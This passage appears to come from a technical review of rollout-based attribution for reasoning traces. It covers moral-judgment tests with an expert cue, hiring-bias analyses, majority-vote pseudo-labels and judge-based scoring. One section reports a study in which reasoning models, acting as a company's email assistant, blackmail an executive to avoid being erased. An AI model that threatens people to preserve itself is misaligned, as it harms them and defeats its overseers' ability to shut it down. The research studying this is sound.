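Attribution is more likely to work in the 95 traces where the model counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong, because that step contains a specific mistake whose effect rollouts could test. Dai and Fan read the traces but did not run such tests. For some commercial models they had only a paraphrase of the hidden reasoning, and a rollout can't continue from a paraphrase as the model would have continued from its own reasoning.

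The problem would remain even if the sample included only correct answers. Of 80 correct answers for sequences longer than a model could normally count, 30 came with no actual counting. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it could not verify the total, and answered 198, which was correct.

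## Tasks with no correct answer to score against

Many tasks that people give language models have no gold answer, such as judging whether somebody behaved badly, deciding how to respond to an email, or writing a letter of condolence. A gold target is undefined for these tasks because there is no correct answer whose probability a step could raise. The other targets can still be used, but each requires the analyst to make a decision that is already made in a mathematics dataset.

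An own-answer target needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. The rule is trivial for a yes-or-no question, but for a letter of condolence the scores depend on which rule is used. No rollout will repeat the original letter word for word, so under exact matching its probability is zero before and after every step. If any letter of condolence counts as a match, the probability is always one. A useful rule is between these extremes, such as "the letter offers practical help". A distribution target needs a set of outcome classes that covers everything the model might produce. A contrast target needs only two named outcomes, but the analyst has to choose the alternative because there is no gold answer to supply it.

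### Moral anecdotes and an expert's opinion

Du and colleagues measured self-advantage on the 100 posts from Scruples with the most votes for "in the wrong". Scruples is a collection of anecdotes whose writers ask an online community whether they were in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, answered A (in the wrong) or B (not in the wrong) for each post twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The researchers sampled 50 rollouts after every sentence of the trace and applied the same changepoint test as on mathematics problems.

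At least one step was consequential in 58% of the plain responses and 15% of the responses to the prompt with the expert's opinion. The share of consequential steps fell from 5.0% to 1.4%, while the traces were similar in length (18.9 and 16.4 sentences on average). With the opinion in the prompt, the model gave the expert's answer for 95 of the 100 posts. It had already given that answer without the opinion for 37 posts and switched to it for 58. It did not switch for the remaining 5.

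In one trace written with the cue, nearly every rollout from the first sentence onward ended in B. The trace later mentions the expert's view and concludes B, but the mention changed nothing because B was already almost certain. This response would pass a test that checks only whether the trace mentions using the cue, even though the step scores show that none of the written reasoning changed the answer.

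These zeros don't prove that the text had no influence, because the expert's opinion stays in the prompt during every rollout and the model can pick it up again wherever the trace breaks off. Macar and colleagues prevented this in an experiment on multiple-choice exam questions. They took traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written under a misleading hint, chose ones that never mention the hint, and moved their opening sentences into a prompt without it. Across 40 questions, the share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they transplanted more of the trace, so the text carried the hint's influence, spread over many sentences. If the hint had stayed in the prompt, the same sentences might all have scored close to zero.

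Every expert opinion in the moral test favoured the same answer, so the test cannot separate the effect of a misleading opinion from the effect of any opinion at all. The number of consequential steps also fell sharply on the 37 posts where the model already agreed with the expert, so an opinion can reduce that number without changing the answer.

### What a community verdict would have measured

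An analyst could have treated the community's verdict as the gold answer. By that standard, the model's accuracy fell from 63% to 5% when the expert's opinion appeared. But the headline comparison would still have been 58% and 15%, apart from any effect of unreadable answers. With only two possible answers, a step's score for the gold answer and its score for the model's own answer differ at most in sign, and a step counts as consequential whatever the sign.

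The signs would have changed in 37 of the plain responses and 95 of the cued ones. A sentence that settled the model on "not in the wrong" would then count as a step toward an error. Whether it was an error is a moral question, and the votes show only what the voters thought. In one anecdote, a colleague kept making unwanted physical advances on a worker, who drove her away by mocking her weight. The voters blamed the worker, but a reader could reasonably disagree.

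All 100 posts also have the same verdict, so the "gold" probability is always the probability of option A. A model that answered A to every post without reading it would look perfect, and any step that made the model more inclined to blame people would look helpful. Including posts where the community cleared the poster would fix this, but the target would still measure agreement with the voters.

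### Outcome classes for choices of action

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, the responses need to be sorted into classes. In Macar and colleagues' main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns from the inbox that an executive will erase it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six classes: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeal and acceptance. Whistleblowing here includes telling the executive's spouse or the board about the affair to stop the shutdown.

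The scores depend on how the analyst divides answers into classes. Suppose a sentence raises explicit blackmail from .40 to .75 and lowers veiled threats from .40 to .05, while acceptance stays at .20. With separate classes, KL divergence is .58 nats, and the own-answer score toward explicit blackmail is +.35. If the analyst merges the two kinds of threat, both scores are zero. Merging them is reasonable when the question is why the model threatened the executive at all, but separate classes are better for studying why the threat was explicit.

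The classes must also be mutually exclusive, but a single email can praise the assistant's work, appeal to business sense and hint at a scandal. The judge's instructions are to choose the dominant strategy, so small changes in emphasis can move a response between classes even when its content hardly changes.

KL ignores how severe the outcomes are. A shift of .30 from veiled threats to explicit blackmail can score the same as a shift of .30 from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The judge in this experiment also rated each response's resistance to the shutdown from 0 to 10. The change in the average rating would be a signed score that accounts for severity, but it would depend on how consistently the judge uses the scale.

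### Keeping a sentence's content out of the trace

Macar and colleagues' resilience score measures how persistently a model brings back an idea they have removed. They resample from the sentence that expressed the idea and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, typically disappearing after one to four rounds.

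*Counterfactual++ importance* is the KL score calculated using only rollouts in which the idea never returns. Self-preservation scored only about .001 to .003, while plans scored higher.

The high score for plans is partly due to the filter, which selects rollouts by what happens later in them. A trace that ends in blackmail nearly always contains a sentence planning it, so discarding every rollout with such a sentence also discards most of the blackmail. Suppose that 80% of rollouts plan and carry out a threat and 20% do neither, whether or not one particular planning sentence is present. That sentence has no effect, but the score would compare 80% blackmail when it is present with 0% in the rollouts that remain after filtering.

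The self-preservation result is more convincing because the same kind of filter barely changed the outcomes. Models that never mentioned their survival made threats about as often. The labelling strengthens the result, because any plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score. However, the threat of erasure remains in the prompt, so self-preservation could still affect the outcome without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

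A binary decision allows a simpler, signed measure. In one hiring experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and the target was the probability of "yes". Nobody can say which decision was correct, but the scores still show which sentences influenced it. For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the probability by 7.5 percentage points on average. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had a very small effect, because earlier sentences had already settled the decision.

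Scores for single sentences can still mislead. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified was a common reason for "no". But in their tables, "So maybe he's overqualified" *raised* the probability of "yes" by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four of the eight résumés. Probably the model had already lowered that probability when it noted the candidate's senior position, and the word "maybe" then softened the objection.

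The same target helped explain a bias in interview decisions. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often in traces about Black women than in traces about White men with the same résumé (the correlation between a sentence group's effect and the difference in its frequency was .25). In a separate regression, the presence of certain sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average. A gold answer would have added little, since the question was why identical qualifications led to different decisions.

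### Majority vote as a substitute

When a correct answer exists but the analyst doesn't have it, the most common substitute is the answer that most rollouts give. Researchers have tested this substitute mainly in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on unlabelled questions by rewarding agreement with its own majority answer.

The weakness appears when most attempts share the same mistake. Suppose a model answers the question about the binary digits of 66666 with 20 in 80% of attempts and with the correct 19 in only 15%. The analyst takes 20 as gold and scores this invented trace:

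| Point in the trace | Probability of 19, 20, other | True gold change | "Gold" change by majority | Own-answer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .15, .80, .05 | | | |
| Multiplies 5 by 4 | .06, .90, .04 | −.09 | +.10 | +.10 |
| Notes that the leading 6 needs three bits | .40, .55, .05 | +.34 | −.35 | −.35 |
| Dismisses the remark | .02, .97, .01 | −.38 | +.42 | +.42 |

The last two columns are identical, so the apparent gold score is an own-answer score. Using it as a training reward would penalize the correction and reward dismissing it. For the rare trace that ends in 19, scoring against the majority label would instead measure movement toward an answer the trace did not give, so the steps that found the solution would look harmful.

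More rollouts cannot repair this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors that come from sampling too few rollouts from errors that come from the model's most common answer being wrong. For a question with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability ½ − γ, a vote among *m* rollouts is wrong with probability at least

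1 − exp(−2*m*γ²).

When a model is right 30% of the time (γ = .20), extra rollouts therefore make the vote more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. The vote produces a wrong label at least 92% of the time with 32 rollouts and at least 99.4% of the time with 64.

Agreement among the rollouts doesn't reveal the problem either. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way on AIME 2025, the majority labels were almost always wrong, yet agreement rose toward 100% while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving a positive label only when one answer clearly dominates and the runner-up is far behind. This rule removes unstable votes, but a wrong answer that leads 80% to 15% could easily pass it.

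Reward accuracy can make a wrong label look better than it is. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is correct, from reward accuracy, the share of individual rollouts that get the right reward. Suppose 30% of rollouts give the wrong answer that becomes the majority label, 10% give the correct answer, and 60% give assorted other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but reward accuracy is 60% because the assorted wrong answers correctly get no reward. The correct rollouts and those that share the majority's mistake all get the wrong reward, and they matter most for telling a good step from a bad one.

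Evidence from outside the model can correct some wrong majority answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. In their method, a language model translates each solution into a short program and runs it, and solutions whose answers match the program's output get extra votes. Training on these weighted votes instead of plain majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on a set of easier problems. The method suits attribution on unlabelled mathematics, but no program can check whether a worker was wrong to insult a colleague. On a moral question, a majority vote only finds the model's usual opinion, and if the prompt included an expert's opinion, the vote would mostly return that instead.

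### Reference texts and judges

For longer answers, an analyst can use a human-written text as the reference and measure how much each step raises that text's probability. This needs no rule for matching answers, but it makes the score sensitive to wording. *RLPR* (2025) uses such probabilities as a training reward and reports that the probability of the whole text, even after adjusting for length, changes too much when words are replaced with synonyms.

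For example, suppose a reference has five tokens with probabilities .9, .9, .9, .9 and .01, because the model gives a different last word more probability. Their geometric mean, which is the length-adjusted probability of the text, is .37. If a reasoning step shifts more probability to the model's word and the reference's last token drops to .0001, the geometric mean falls to .15, while the ordinary average only falls from .722 to .720. *RLPR* therefore uses the ordinary average. This keeps the score from dropping sharply when the model favors a synonym, but it can also hide a low probability on a single word that matters, such as "not".

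Long references cause another difficulty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason in ways that raise the log-probability of a written proof. The reasoning quickly became much shorter. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability rose from −1.287 to −1.112, but training directly on the proofs without reasoning reached −1.113. This is probably because a model predicts most words of a long text from the words just before them, so reasoning written beforehand adds little. If so, reasoning steps scored against a long reference would get small scores even when the reasoning was useful.

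A reference is also only one of many acceptable answers, so a step that leads to an equally good letter with a different structure may lower the reference's probability and look like a mistake.

A judge model avoids dependence on one text by deciding whether each rollout's answer is good. The target is then the probability that the judge approves. If the judge accepts a share *s* of good answers and a share *f* of bad ones, a step's measured effect is

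(*s* − *f*) × the true change in the probability of a good answer.

With *s* = .90 and *f* = .20, a true change of .30 appears as .21. Such errors shrink all the scores by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking of the steps, but they do make small effects harder to detect.

The formula holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same before and after the step. If the judge favours confident writing, a step that makes the final text sound more confident gets a positive score even if the content is no better. Before using a judge as a substitute for gold, an analyst can have people grade some rollouts from before and after the highest-scoring steps, where the judge's bias would do the most damage.

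### Predicting correctness without labels

Another way to manage without labels is to keep the own-answer target and ask whether its course over the trace predicts correctness. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, do this for multiple-choice questions. They force an answer after every step and convert the model's scores for the options into probabilities. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability of the model's own final answer after step *i* of *T*. The best of their three measures is a weighted average:

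score = Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(β*i*/*T*).

A positive β gives later steps more weight. The difference between two successive values of *q* is the own-answer score of the step between them. STEP instead averages the values of *q* to score the whole response.

The table gives each model's accuracy and the measure's AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

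| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B AUROC | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71% | .76 | 61% | .82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 81% | .77 | 74% | .82 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 90% | .84 | 89% | .92 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88% | .78 | 79% | .89 |

Measures based only on the token probabilities of the generated text scored between .48 and .59, so how the trace develops adds a lot of information. A simpler measure, which counts how often the final answer was already the most likely one, scored between .65 and .87. On Belebele, it was slightly better than STEP's weighted average at picking out wrong answers, according to a metric suited to rare errors. Using exact probabilities therefore brings a modest gain when the main aim is to catch mistakes.

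The method works because the models were usually less certain in the steps leading to a wrong answer. It fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer throughout. If a wrong option has probability .98 after all four steps of a trace, it scores .98 whatever the value of β. A correct option whose probability rises from .20 to .30, .90 and .95 scores only .89 with β = 5. Increasing β further does not solve this, because models are nearly certain of their answer in the last steps whether it is right or wrong, as Yu and colleagues found. The improvement levelled off at β values of about 5 to 10.

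A misleading cue could produce many such errors. In the moral test, the expert's opinion could make the model's answer almost certain from the first sentence. If forced answers behave like the rollouts in that test, STEP would rate many of the cued responses as more reliable than the uncued ones, even though agreement with the community fell from 63 posts to 5 with the cue.

STEP also requires a fixed list of options that differ in their first token, so it cannot score a letter or an essay. Yu and colleagues suggest building the list from the model's most probable answers at each step. For free text, this would again require a rule for which answers count as the same, and the list would still omit any answer that was never among the most probable.
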